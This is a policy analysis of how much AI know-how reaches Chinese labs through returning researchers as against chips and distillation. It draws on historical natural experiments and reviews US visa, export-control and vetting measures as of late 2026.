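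In June, Yao was still answering questions about whether Tencent had fallen behind. He replied that new opportunities would inevitably emerge, according to Deng (2026) in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*. Hy4 followed in November. In Tencent's own tests, it beat Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on every task and had mixed results against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3*. On Code Arena, an outside leaderboard, Hy4's August preview ranked only 23rd for web development.

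But Tencent also changed almost everything else. Hy4 has 770 billion parameters, up from 295 billion in Hy3, and Tencent's capital spending rose 176% year on year, to 52.8 billion yuan ($7.9 billion). If the compute behind its models grew by the same factor, that alone would account for nearly five months of progress, at 3.25 months per doubling. Spending on buildings and servers isn't the same as training compute, so the true figure could be much smaller. Still, an effect of that size could far exceed anything one hire contributed.

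In July, Tencent also merged its language department with its multimodal department, which builds models that handle images, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says* (2026). The same month it announced the arrival of Yonglong Tian, another former OpenAI researcher who had worked with Yao. TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026) reports that he was head of multimodal models by September. Hy4 can read images and charts, which earlier models in the line could not, but four months is a short time for one person to have brought that about.

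Tencent says Hy4 still trails the best closed models in research-level mathematics and long coding tasks. On 23 November, Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models Without Chasing Benchmarks* (2026) reported that the team saw most room for improvement in post-training and was investing heavily in large-scale reinforcement learning. Yao knew that kind of work first-hand, having led OpenAI's first agent that could operate a computer. Nearly a year after he arrived, Tencent was still building the capacity to do it at scale, which takes a team, software and chips as well as a researcher who knows what to build.

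**Moonshot** cannot be compared before and after a returnee joined, because a returnee, Yang Zhilin, founded it in 2023. Yang studied at Tsinghua and took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was lead author of widely cited papers. Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?* cites Moonshot's Kimi K3 model as an example of what the United States loses when a researcher like Yang goes home.

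It is harder to say which know-how Yang took home, because Sheehan and Zhuang describe a university career, not a job at a frontier lab. By Cottier's central estimate, the secrets a departing researcher takes lose half their value every six months, which would leave only about 2% after three years. Research judgement and contacts last longer, and may explain why Yang could raise money and recruit staff. But Moonshot has since raised more than a billion dollars, and according to Anthropic and the White House it also distilled Claude and rented chips abroad. A founder with no foreign experience might have built a similar model with the same resources, or might never have obtained them.

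At **ByteDance**, by contrast, a very senior hire does not seem to have made up for the decision not to distil other companies' models. By May 2026 its head of AI research was Wu Yonghui, a former vice-president of research at Google who had helped to develop the Gemini models. Few returnees from any US lab have been more senior. Yet in July, ByteDance's founder acknowledged that the company was falling behind because it had chosen not to distil. Without Wu it might have fallen further behind, so his effect could still be large.

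**Alibaba** hired Zhou Hao from Google DeepMind, but his effect on its progress would be hard to measure. The margin of error around the ECI score of its earlier flagship, Qwen3-Max, covers most of a year's progress, so an improvement of two or three months would be too small to detect. Alibaba also distilled Claude far more than any other company that Anthropic accused of doing so. Researchers therefore couldn't use a later Qwen model's score to distinguish Zhou's contribution from Claude's.

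### DeepSeek as a comparison

DeepSeek is the natural control because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, took both his degrees at Zhejiang University in China and recruited mainly at home. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the authors of the lab's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. They reconstructed each author's career from the institutions attached to their publications. An update by the Hoover Institution (2026) added the papers on V3.2 and V4 and applied a stricter rule for including authors:

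| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |

More than half of the DeepSeek authors with known careers have never worked or studied outside China. In the 2025 study, the median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for OpenAI's o1 system card authors. The 31 people who appeared on all five DeepSeek papers had a median of 501.

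Zegart and Johnston describe the pattern of authors with US ties as a one-way transfer of knowledge that benefits China, and they note in the update that these 80 authors are the most cited group in the pool. Other details make the transfer look smaller. Of the 49 such authors in the first study, 31 had spent only one year in the United States. Most of the US institutions on the list are universities, and Google is the only frontier AI developer. One author had a Google affiliation, and it was current, so any know-how that person carried probably went from China to the United States.

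The catalogue also seems to have confused people with similar names. The US institutions it lists for a team of language-model researchers include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen. It even records Liang as moving several times between China and the United States. OpenAlex assigns papers to people partly by name, and several researchers can share one name, as with the two Yao Shunyus.

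The 31 regulars provide a further check on the data. Anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, so the two groups of 31 should be the same people. Yet in 2025 half of the 28 with known careers had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and in 2026 only ten of the 31 had. Their earlier careers can't have changed in a year. The more likely cause is new or corrected entries in the catalogue, so the figures for US ties could easily be out by several percentage points.

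These errors probably exaggerate the US connection, since a false match is more likely to add a foreign institution than to remove one. The method also has an opposite bias, because it relies on publications and would miss an engineer who spent three years at OpenAI without publishing anything.

The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 had a degree from outside China. This is consistent with the Hoover figures, which count an internship or a year as a visiting student as an affiliation, though neither confers a degree. The Hoover data links Daya Guo, one of the core contributors, to a US university and to Microsoft's British research lab.

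With this team, DeepSeek was among the first to answer OpenAI's o1, and its V4 Pro trailed US models by three to eight months. Moonshot's K3 trailed by about five months, though scaling01 measured that gap differently. The labs are so close that which one looks better depends on the test. If every returnee-led lab were far ahead of DeepSeek, people would have to be the main channel for know-how. DeepSeek also seems to have distilled Claude far less than Moonshot did.

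DeepSeek can still read what Moonshot publishes and study the weights of other Chinese models, so know-how that returnees brought to other labs may reach it a few months later. Comparing DeepSeek with those labs therefore shows how much a lab gains from having its own returnees, but not what would happen if no Chinese lab had any.

### What range the evidence allows

If US labs have 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, Chinese labs make up about six months by means other than chips. Distillation accounts for three of those months at the low estimate, so on this estimate researchers account for at most half of the six.

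A share of half is implausible, because DeepSeek reached the front rank in China mostly through published work and its own ideas. If people accounted for three-fifths of the remaining three months, their share would be 30%, which is a generous upper limit. If we assume a tenfold advantage in compute and a higher estimate for distillation, almost nothing is left to attribute to people.

The lower bound is harder to set. It should be above zero, because Yao changed Tencent's data and aims within months, and because companies with expert staff keep paying large sums for people like him. They could be overpaying, or paying for reputation, but it would be odd if none of them gained anything. The lower bound of 5% is a judgement, not a calculation. The evidence therefore allows a range of roughly 5% to 30%, and the lower half fits DeepSeek and ByteDance better.

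More cases like these wouldn't narrow the uncertainty much. Companies tend to hire a famous researcher in the same year they decide to spend heavily on AI, so the effect of the hire is hard to separate from the effect of the chips. The counts cover only people who publish, so they can miss engineers who know how to keep a large training run going. Months of progress are also a crude measure of know-how because the channels reinforce one another. For example, distilled data is more useful to a lab that employs someone who knows how to use it.

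The share of know-how that people supply also varies between labs and over time. A newcomer gains more from one veteran than an experienced lab does, so a figure for Tencent in 2025 wouldn't apply to DeepSeek in 2026. The share can also change when nobody moves. Suppose that people supply one unit of know-how, distillation three and everything else two, so the people's share is 17%. If US labs' defences then cut distillation by 90%, people still supply one unit, but their share rises to 30% because the total is smaller.

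## What happened when movement or contact was cut in the past

Tencent hired Yao Shunyu while it was also spending far more on computing, so nobody can tell how much of its later progress came from him. The effect of researcher mobility is easier to isolate in several past cases, when a war, a law or a government order suddenly changed who could travel, talk or change jobs for reasons that had little to do with how well the researchers were working. Economists call these events natural experiments.

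Studies of past cuts in movement or contact usually use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group. This isolates the effect of the cut if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the cut also hurt the comparison group, the true loss is larger than the estimate.

### The scientific boycott of 1914 to 1926

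The First World War split scientists into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured the disruption using the dates Harvard's librarians stamped on journal issues as they arrived. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, and seven between 1915 and 1918.

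After World War I, Allied scientists founded an International Research Council that kept their former enemies out of most meetings. Germany sent 70 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912 and none in 1920 or 1924. The boycott weakened over time and ended in June 1926.

Scientists lost track of the other side's work. The share of their references to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to references to research from home. Citations to the enemy's prewar papers held up, which suggests that scientists didn't know about the newer papers, rather than that they refused to cite them out of resentment. The titles of papers in the two camps also became less alike, so their research probably diverged.

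Iaria and colleagues compared the output of fields that had relied on research from the enemy camp before the war with that of fields that had not. US biochemists had relied heavily on German work, and 32% of their references to the most important papers were to work from the Central camp, compared with 6% for US biologists. After 1914 the biochemists published about 33% fewer papers a year than they would have if they had kept pace with the biologists. Physicists in Italy depended even more on foreign work, and their output fell 55% relative to a field whose citations to frontier research were all to work from home.

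Losing access to the top 1% of papers, ranked by later citations, did about twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3%. Scientists of above-average productivity lost five to 15 times more output, in absolute terms, than the rest.

War disrupts research in many other ways, so much of the study tests whether those could explain the results. The results held when the economists allowed for different trends in each field and camp, war deaths in each country and fighting on its territory. Obituaries of more than 6,500 scientists showed no sign that those who relied on foreign research had died in unusual numbers. Leaving out chemists, who did more weapons work than other scientists, changed little. Citations by scientists in neutral countries to research from the warring camps did not fall. These checks make lost contact the most likely cause, although they can't separate the effect of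 late journals from that of cancelled conferences and visits.

The two fields with published examples, US biochemistry and Italian physics, were both on the Allied side, which organised the boycott. Germany had won more than 40% of the prewar Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, so by shutting out German scientists the Allies also cut themselves off from some of the best work in the world. This is more like China limiting its own researchers' travel than the US limiting Chinese visitors.

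The cut also went much further than any mobility control would today. A student whom the United States refuses a visa can still read a new paper within minutes of its release. US labs now publish so little about their methods that outsiders are roughly as cut off from them as a chemist waiting for a German journal was in 1917. But that secrecy affects other US labs as well as Chinese ones, and limits on movement didn't create it.

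By 1927 the German chemistry journal was reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before World War I, but the scientists who had depended on enemy research still hadn't recovered their relative output in 1930. The sample includes only people who held university posts by 1914. Younger scientists, who were not yet set in their topics, may have caught up sooner.

### Sending people home

If researchers carry know-how, forcing them to go home should spread it. The US government's Fulbright programme provides a test. It pays for foreign students to take graduate degrees, but requires them to spend two years in their home country before they can apply for a visa to stay in the United States long term.

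Kahn and MacGarvie (2013), in *Do Return Requirements Increase International Knowledge Diffusion?*, paired 249 science and engineering fellows who were required to return home with 249 foreign students who were not. Each pair came from the same doctoral programme and, where possible, had the same adviser, graduation year and home region. They then counted how often scientists in each person's home country had cited that person's papers up to 2007.

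On average, a fellow's paper received 113% more citations from scientists in the author's home country than a paper by someone in the comparison group. The difference came mainly from fellows from poorer countries, whose papers had more than three times as many home-country citations. For fellows from richer countries, the difference was too small to be reliable. The gap widened over the ten years after the doctorate, and most of it disappeared once Kahn and MacGarvie accounted for where each person lived. Years of working near colleagues therefore seem to matter more than having studied a topic of local interest.

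The rule sent some fellows to third countries instead of home, since a government that makes researchers leave doesn't choose where they go next. Fellows from poorer countries were 46 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to be living in their own country. Fellows from richer countries were 27 points more likely to be at home and 27 points more likely to be in a third country.

On average, US scientists cited fellows who had to return home about as often as the comparison group. They cited fellows from poorer countries about 36% less per paper, but that result weakened in further tests. The fellows' links to US research showed signs of fading after roughly nine years. The published version of the study, Kahn and MacGarvie (2016), concludes that return requirements mainly benefit countries with weak science.

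China's AI research is strong, which suggests that Chinese labs would gain relatively little from a return rule. But the fellows studied included none from China or India, and a return rule would send home far more Chinese graduates than it did fellows from most countries. Of the foreign students who earned US science doctorates in 2002, 62% were still in the United States five years later, compared with 92% of the Chinese students.

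The design has other weaknesses. According to a comment printed with an earlier study, Kahn and MacGarvie's *Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation*, the programme does not appear to pick its fellows at random. Citations also record only public research. People who go home straight after a doctorate have usually not worked in a frontier lab, so these results are better evidence about student visas than about the return of senior engineers.

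The best-known precedent for restricting a researcher's movement is the case of Qian Xuesen. He came to the United States from China in 1935, earned a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and helped to found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the US government withdrew his security clearance, alleging that he had been a member of the Communist Party. When he tried to go home, officials detained him for two weeks. The government ordered his deportation but kept him in the country for another five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. It let him leave in 1955, during talks over Americans held in China.

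A year later Qian became the first head of the Fifth Academy, the Chinese defence ministry's new missile institute. China launched a copy of a Soviet missile in 1960, successfully tested a missile of its own design in 1964 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970. Historians credit Qian mainly as an organiser. He persuaded China's leaders that the country could build missiles, planned the programme and trained engineers who had never worked on a rocket.

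Qian Xuesen's five years of detention in the United States probably made his secrets stale. He had no access to classified work after 1950, and rockets had changed a great deal by the time he left. In Beijing he used his grasp of the whole subject and his experience of how a large research project runs, which did not go out of date as quickly. A ban on changing employers for a year or two would have the same limitation today, because researchers would keep most of their general knowledge and experience even if their secrets went stale.

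Nobody can say how many years Qian saved China, because the Soviet Union also supplied missiles, drawings and advisers from 1957 to 1960, and other leading designers, including Ren Xinmin, Tu Shou'e and Liang Shoupan, had also studied in the United States. China had hardly any rocket engineers in 1955, so a single expert could shape the entire field. It now has thousands of AI engineers, and DeepSeek became a leading lab largely without returnees, so an equally able person would probably make much less difference. The United States also lost the work Qian would have done in California.

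### Michigan's accidental law

A non-compete clause bars departing employees from working for competitors for a set period. Michigan had refused to enforce such clauses since 1905. In March 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust law that repealed the old ban, apparently without noticing. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) found no mention of non-competes as a motive in more than 20 pages of legislative analysis, and quotes a Michigan employment lawyer who said the change had come "really out of the blue".

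Employers in Michigan could now enforce non-compete clauses, while courts in ten other states, including California, still would not. Marx and colleagues followed 98,468 inventors who had patented in any of the 11 states before the change. They counted a job move whenever two successive patents by the same inventor belonged to different organisations. This method misses inventors who stopped patenting and jobs that produced no patent, but the rate should be similar in every state.

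Relative to other states, the rate at which inventors outside the car industry changed jobs fell by 19.8% in Michigan. The effect was stronger for inventors with narrow specialisms and for those whose work built mainly on their own employer's patents. An inventor one standard deviation more specialised than average was a further 12.4% less likely to move. The journal version, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, reports the same pattern. Frontier AI engineers closely resemble the inventors who were most affected, so a non-compete might restrain them more than it restrained the average inventor.

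Four-fifths of the moves still happened, though. A non-compete depends on courts to enforce it, and judges' attitudes change. Louis Rabaut, a lawyer active in the state at the time, rated Michigan's willingness to enforce the clauses at one out of ten before the law and eight immediately afterwards. He said it later settled between four and six, once judges "got sick of noncompetes". Inventors could also move to California, whose courts would not apply another state's rules.

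If people who move supply 5% to 30% of the know-how that reaches Chinese labs, and each carries about the same amount, stopping a fifth of the moves would cut the total inflow by only 1% to 6%.

Marx and colleagues compared Michigan's patenting rate with that of a "synthetic" Michigan, a weighted average of other states chosen to match its earlier record, but did not measure what rival firms lost. The two rates stayed close after 1985. Michigan began to fall behind only in 1995, and part of that gap came from a patent boom in California. Some employers concluded that noncompete clauses had hurt them too, because the rule that kept their own staff in place also made it harder to hire from competitors.

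### Which side lost from the China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ran until early 2022. Many of its cases concerned academics who hadn't disclosed Chinese affiliations or income. The campaign made joint research riskier without forbidding it. The number of researchers with posts in both countries fell by more than 20% in three years, according to the South China Morning Post's *US scientists keep ties with Chinese peers despite crackdown*. In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans. After 2018, the first group's citations fell by 6% and its papers in top journals by about 9%, relative to the second group. The total number of papers fell by only about 1%, so the damage was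 mostly to quality. Affected researchers found new co-authors, but these were less accomplished on average. Losses were largest for the best researchers, as in the boycott of the 1920s, and for those in fields that US scientists dominate.

The United States lost output as well. Aghion and colleagues report that another team found losses of similar size per affected US life sciences researcher. They think China's total loss was larger, because 146,000 Chinese researchers had US partners in 2018 and only 99,000 US researchers had Chinese ones. By their rough calculation, China published about 60,000 top-journal papers in 2021 instead of 72,000, but only 4% fewer papers overall, and its upward trend continued. The 12,000-paper loss is the weakest of these figures because it extends the results for one group to the whole country. Two other studies that Aghion and colleagues cite found a much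 smaller effect on Chinese researchers, or no difference in productivity. The results also apply poorly to frontier AI labs, which keep their best methods secret and so have few joint papers to lose.

### The 2022 rule on "US persons"

On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It also required any "US person" to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, as well as anyone in the United States. The restriction applied to processors of roughly the 14-nanometre generation or newer, flash memory with at least 128 layers and the denser kinds of working memory.

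Unlike a visa refusal, this rule could reach people who already worked in China's chip industry. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 senior executives with US citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. They could apply for a licence, leave their jobs or give up their citizenship. Within days, the US equipment makers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA were withdrawing staff from Chinese plants, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, told its US staff to stop serving customers in China. YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, reportedly asked employees with US passports to leave.

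Some of the gaps were easy to fill. ASML could send engineers of other nationalities, and Chinese engineers could move up into senior posts. Other people changed their citizenship and kept their jobs. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, had been a US citizen, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese. In 2023 the Commerce Department exempted people who worked for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, so the rule then mainly affected employees of Chinese firms.

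Production continued. In August 2023, ten months after the rule, Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC had already made simpler 7-nanometre chips before the rule. YMTC's 232-layer memory was on sale by the end of 2022, and its next generation reached shops a little over two years later, in early 2025. Samsung took about a year and a half between comparable generations.

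That comparison suggests a delay of several months at YMTC, but it can't show how much of the delay came from losing staff. YMTC lost its US suppliers' machines and spare parts at the same time, and in December 2022 Washington added it to a trade blacklist. Comparing plants doesn't separate the effects either, because the rule on people and the ban on equipment hit the same factories in the same week. The restrictions also cost US suppliers money. Lam Research expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in revenue in 2023, though mostly from lost equipment sales.

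A similar rule for AI would miss many returnees because it wouldn't cover Chinese citizens who studied or worked in the United States and went home without becoming permanent residents. The sudden departure of outside staff would also probably disrupt an AI lab less than a chip factory, because a lab can run its own training software while a factory depends on visiting engineers to install and repair its suppliers' machines.

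### How large the effects were

| Case | Effect on the side that the measure restricted or sent people to | Effect on the side that imposed it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boycott, 1914–1926 | Lower output in fields that relied on enemy research, in both camps taken together | US biochemists' output down 33% relative to biologists' | Sharp fall after 1914, no relative recovery by 1930 |
| Fulbright return rule | Home citations per paper up 113%, mostly in poorer countries | No average loss of US citations | Grew over ten years |
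| Qian's deportation, 1955 | China gained an organiser for its missile programme | Lost his later work | Nearly nine years to a successful missile of China's own design |
| Michigan's non-competes, 1985 | Rivals' losses unmeasured; job moves down 19.8% | Patenting little changed at first | Any fall in patenting began about 1995 |
| China Initiative, 2018 | Affected researchers' citations down 6%, top-journal papers down 9% | Similar losses per affected US life scientist | Widened in the years after 2018 |
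| US-persons rule, 2022 | Possibly several months at YMTC, together with the equipment ban | Lost sales, mainly from the equipment ban | Staff left within days |

These percentages imply rough delays if papers and citations measure progress, which is a generous assumption. Work that would have taken two years takes about a month and a half longer at 94% of the former speed and about two and a half months longer at 91%, the two figures for the China Initiative. At 67%, the figure for US biochemistry after 1914, it takes almost a year longer.

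The boycott therefore slowed research far more than the other cuts did, and it was the only one that blocked papers as well as people. When papers still circulated, the measured losses were under a tenth, even among the researchers the policy hit directly. A whole country slows by less than its most exposed researchers do, unless those researchers set the pace. They may do so in frontier AI, because a few labs do most of the leading work and both studies of lost contact found that the strongest researchers suffered most.

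The effects also took different amounts of time to appear. A cut in contact reduced output within a few years, and the US-persons rule left some posts vacant almost at once. Forced returns helped the researchers' home countries, but more slowly. The Fulbright fellows' influence at home was still growing ten years after their doctorates, and China's missile programme took most of a decade to produce a working design of its own. A government that expels researchers may see no harm for years, even if the rival eventually gains.

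## What US limits stop, where they leak and what they cost

The United States limits the movement of AI researchers through a mix of visa rules, export rules, job contracts and criminal law, most of it written to address other problems. Nearly all of these limits apply to people who want to enter the country or who already work in a lab. Hardly any can stop a Chinese citizen who has learned the work and wants to go home, as Yao Shunyu did when he left OpenAI for Tencent.

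| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | Move it blocks | When a rival would feel it, if it were in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 | No end date | Entry of some Chinese graduate students | After five years or more |
| Four-year cap on student stays | A judge struck it down in November | Long degrees, including most doctorates | After several years |
| Limits on student internships | On hold since November | Work inside a lab during a degree | After a year or two |
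| $100,000 fee for H-1B work visas | Two courts have blocked it | Hiring from abroad | After a year or more |
| Deemed-export rules | In force | Access to controlled technology inside a lab | Within months |
| Staff vetting | Each lab sets its own | Access to the most sensitive roles | Within months |
| Non-compete clauses | California courts refuse to enforce them | A move to a competitor | Within months |
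| Trade-secret law | In force | Taking secrets, but not leaving | Seldom, because cases take years |

### Student visas

President Trump issued Proclamation 10043 in May 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from entering on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have ties to an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of putting civilian research to military use. The Biden administration kept it. The proclamation doesn't apply to undergraduates, and it covers only student and exchange visas, so a US company can still sponsor a barred researcher for a work visa. The bar depends on a student's past institutions and funding, so an AI researcher from a university without military ties can still come.

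The students it turned away in 2020 would have finished their doctorates around 2025 or 2026. Any effect on Chinese labs is therefore only starting now and would be very hard to separate from everything else that has changed since.

The government went further in May 2025, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. The State Department also suspended all student visa interviews that month and screened applicants' social media more closely once interviews resumed, according to UA.News' *New international student enrollment in the US falls 18%*. By August, Trump was saying 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

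Two measures from the summer of 2026 applied to students of every nationality. In July the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a rule that would have admitted students for up to four years, instead of for as long as their course lasted. Nearly every foreign doctoral student would have had to apply for an extension to finish, because most doctorates take longer than four years. Judge Dennis Saylor struck the rule down on 16 November, according to National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods*. He wrote that the department was trying to discourage "the very activity" that Congress had meant to encourage, according to The Straits Times' *US judge tosses new visa rules for foreign students, journalists*. The government had already appealed against his earlier order putting the rule on hold.

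The second measure ruled out elective internships for foreign students. They can work during their degree if the job counts as part of the course, but in August officials limited this to training that every student on the degree must do. Another judge suspended the change on 17 November, a day after Saylor's ruling, according to *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026) by the law firm Jackson Lewis.

The limit on internships could have affected a rival sooner than any other student rule, because an internship is often a doctoral student's first look at how a frontier lab works and comes years before a permanent job. But a lab could have offered the same internship at an office abroad.

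### Work visas

The H-1B is the main US work visa for skilled foreigners, who need an employer to sponsor them for a particular job. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B workers, mostly those applying from abroad. A judge in Massachusetts ruled in June 2026 that the payment was an unlawful tax (Gulf News, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). Raymond (2026) reported in July that the government had failed to get that ruling suspended (*Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*).

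Trump extended the $100,000 H-1B payment for another year on 18 September 2026, and a court in California blocked it again twelve days later. Employers don't have to pay it for now, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*, but DHS intends to collect it if the courts later allow it. DHS has also proposed a separate fee of $103,265, which would be harder to avoid because it would cover students already in the country who want to stay to work.

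Neither fee would seriously hinder a frontier lab that badly wanted someone. At the assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, running a cluster of 10,000 chips for five hours costs $100,000. Labs can also use the O-1 visa for people of "extraordinary ability", which the payment never applied to.

The fee seems to have put off other employers. Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* quotes a White House claim that requests for H-1B visas from applicants abroad fell by nearly 97%. The White House had reason to present the policy as a success, and the figure doesn't separate out AI researchers. The newspaper also reports that registrations fell by nearly 40% after DHS replaced the random visa lottery with one that favours higher wages. If the number of visas stays the same, a 40% drop raises the average applicant's chances by two-thirds.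 Applicants with high salaries, which frontier labs can offer, would gain even more.

The H-1B measures are mainly about wages and outsourcing, and Chinese workers received only 12% of approvals in 2023, so the measures are poorly suited to keeping know-how from Chinese labs. Some US companies have responded by moving work abroad. Gulf News reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, has moved to expand in India.

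### Deemed exports

Under US export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, so a Chinese engineer with a green card can see controlled technology that one on a work visa may not.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes how this works. An employer must first decide whether a job would expose someone to controlled technology. If it would, an exception may apply to people from friendly countries, but not to Chinese citizens. For them, the employer must apply for an individual licence and submit a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. Military technology falls under separate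 rules, and the government's policy there is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens.

These rules suit a factory with a fixed set of secret drawings better than an AI lab, because nobody knows in advance everything a model will write. A lab testing whether an unreleased model can help make a chemical weapon may produce controlled information during the test, and whoever runs the test will see it. Just Security recommends that labs record what staff ask their models and what the models answer, because a log of who opened which file would not capture this information.

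On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same powers to tell Anthropic that it needed a licence to share two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with any foreigner anywhere. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff's access to them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. Fortune (2026) reports that five Democratic senators later cited the order in a letter criticising the government's "unpredictable approach" to frontier AI.

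Just Security, citing The Information, says officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models altogether. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that June, but the government could issue a letter like the one it sent Anthropic about any future model.

Cutting off an engineer's access works much faster than refusing a student visa. The engineer stops learning new methods immediately, so a rival that hires them six months later gets six months' less knowledge. But the engineer keeps everything they already know and has a good reason to look for another job. Much of that knowledge probably isn't on any control list, because it isn't a weapon design or a chip blueprint. A recipe for mixing training data or a hunch about which experiments will fail can still be very valuable.

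### Vetting inside the labs

Labs also vet people themselves. *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, a PYMNTS summary of a June 2024 Financial Times report, describes Google and OpenAI screening staff and applicants more strictly, and the investment firm Sequoia encouraging some of the companies it funds to do the same.

In an April 2026 letter, Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley asked nine AI companies how many Chinese citizens they employed, how many of those could access model weights, and which jobs, if any, were closed to them (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). The senators argue that the Chinese government pressures Chinese people abroad who work on frontier AI, and that those with family or money in China are especially exposed. Because their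 concern is coercion, it applies even to researchers who don't want to help Beijing.

Just Security suggests three levels of checking. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who could copy a model's weights would go through something close to a security clearance. The questions about regular travel, continuing relationships and business ties come from the rules on military technology.

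This is fairer than a rule based on nationality, but perhaps not by much. A Chinese researcher who visits her parents every year and phones them every week has regular travel and continuing contact, so a strict reviewer could exclude most Chinese staff without mentioning nationality.

California law also makes thorough background checks harder. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone must tell that person what the inquiry covers, get their written consent and give them a copy of the report if they ask. A specialist in economic espionage told the Senate that this can prevent checks on foreign influence, because companies don't want to show candidates a counterintelligence assessment. A June 2026 presidential memorandum lists help with vetting among the support that federal agencies can give AI companies. The government could therefore keep the sensitive findings and send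 the lab only a recommendation.

Vetting is better at finding spies than at predicting who will later leave to work for a rival. A researcher with no suspicious contacts can pass every check, work at a lab for three years and then accept a better job in Shenzhen.

### When someone resigns

Ordinary workers in the United States don't need permission to leave the country. But a Cold War immigration regulation lets officials stop a foreigner whose departure would harm US interests, such as someone likely to disclose defence information. Using it on an engineer who knows how to train language models would stretch it a long way, and courts would probably hear a challenge quickly. The case of Qian Xuesen is a discouraging precedent, because the government kept him from leaving for five years and still lost him.

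Employers can use contracts instead, but most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where courts won't enforce non-compete clauses. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban the clauses nationwide in 2024, but a federal court in Texas blocked the ban and the commission dropped its appeal the following year, so each state still sets its own law. Even in a state that enforces the clauses, a US judge has little power over someone who has already moved to Beijing.

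Paid leave is the other contractual option. The employee resigns, stays on the payroll for some months and agrees not to start a new job until the leave ends. The secrets become outdated in the meantime, and the employee has less reason to object than under an unpaid ban. But a lab can't know which leavers are going to China, so it has to pay all of them or single out its Chinese staff. Someone with a large enough offer from a Chinese company can also give up the pay and start the new job early.

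Trade-secret law punishes people who take confidential information, but it lets researchers take their general skills to a new employer. Enforcement is also slow. Linwei Ding was convicted more than three and a half years after he began copying Google's files, and by then most of them would have lost their value to a competitor. Prosecution may still discourage others, although Ding's sentence of less than a year is a weak deterrent.

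### What Congress is working on

Members of Congress have paid far more attention to chips than to people. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes four bills that lawmakers were pushing late in 2026, none of which concerns lab staff. The bills would give Congress a say in chip exports, make chipmakers track where their processors are, press allies to stop selling China chipmaking machines or repairing them, and let the Commerce Department regulate rented computing power. Two senators introduced another package in August that would tighten export controls, track China's AI capabilities and protect US technology from espionage, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026).

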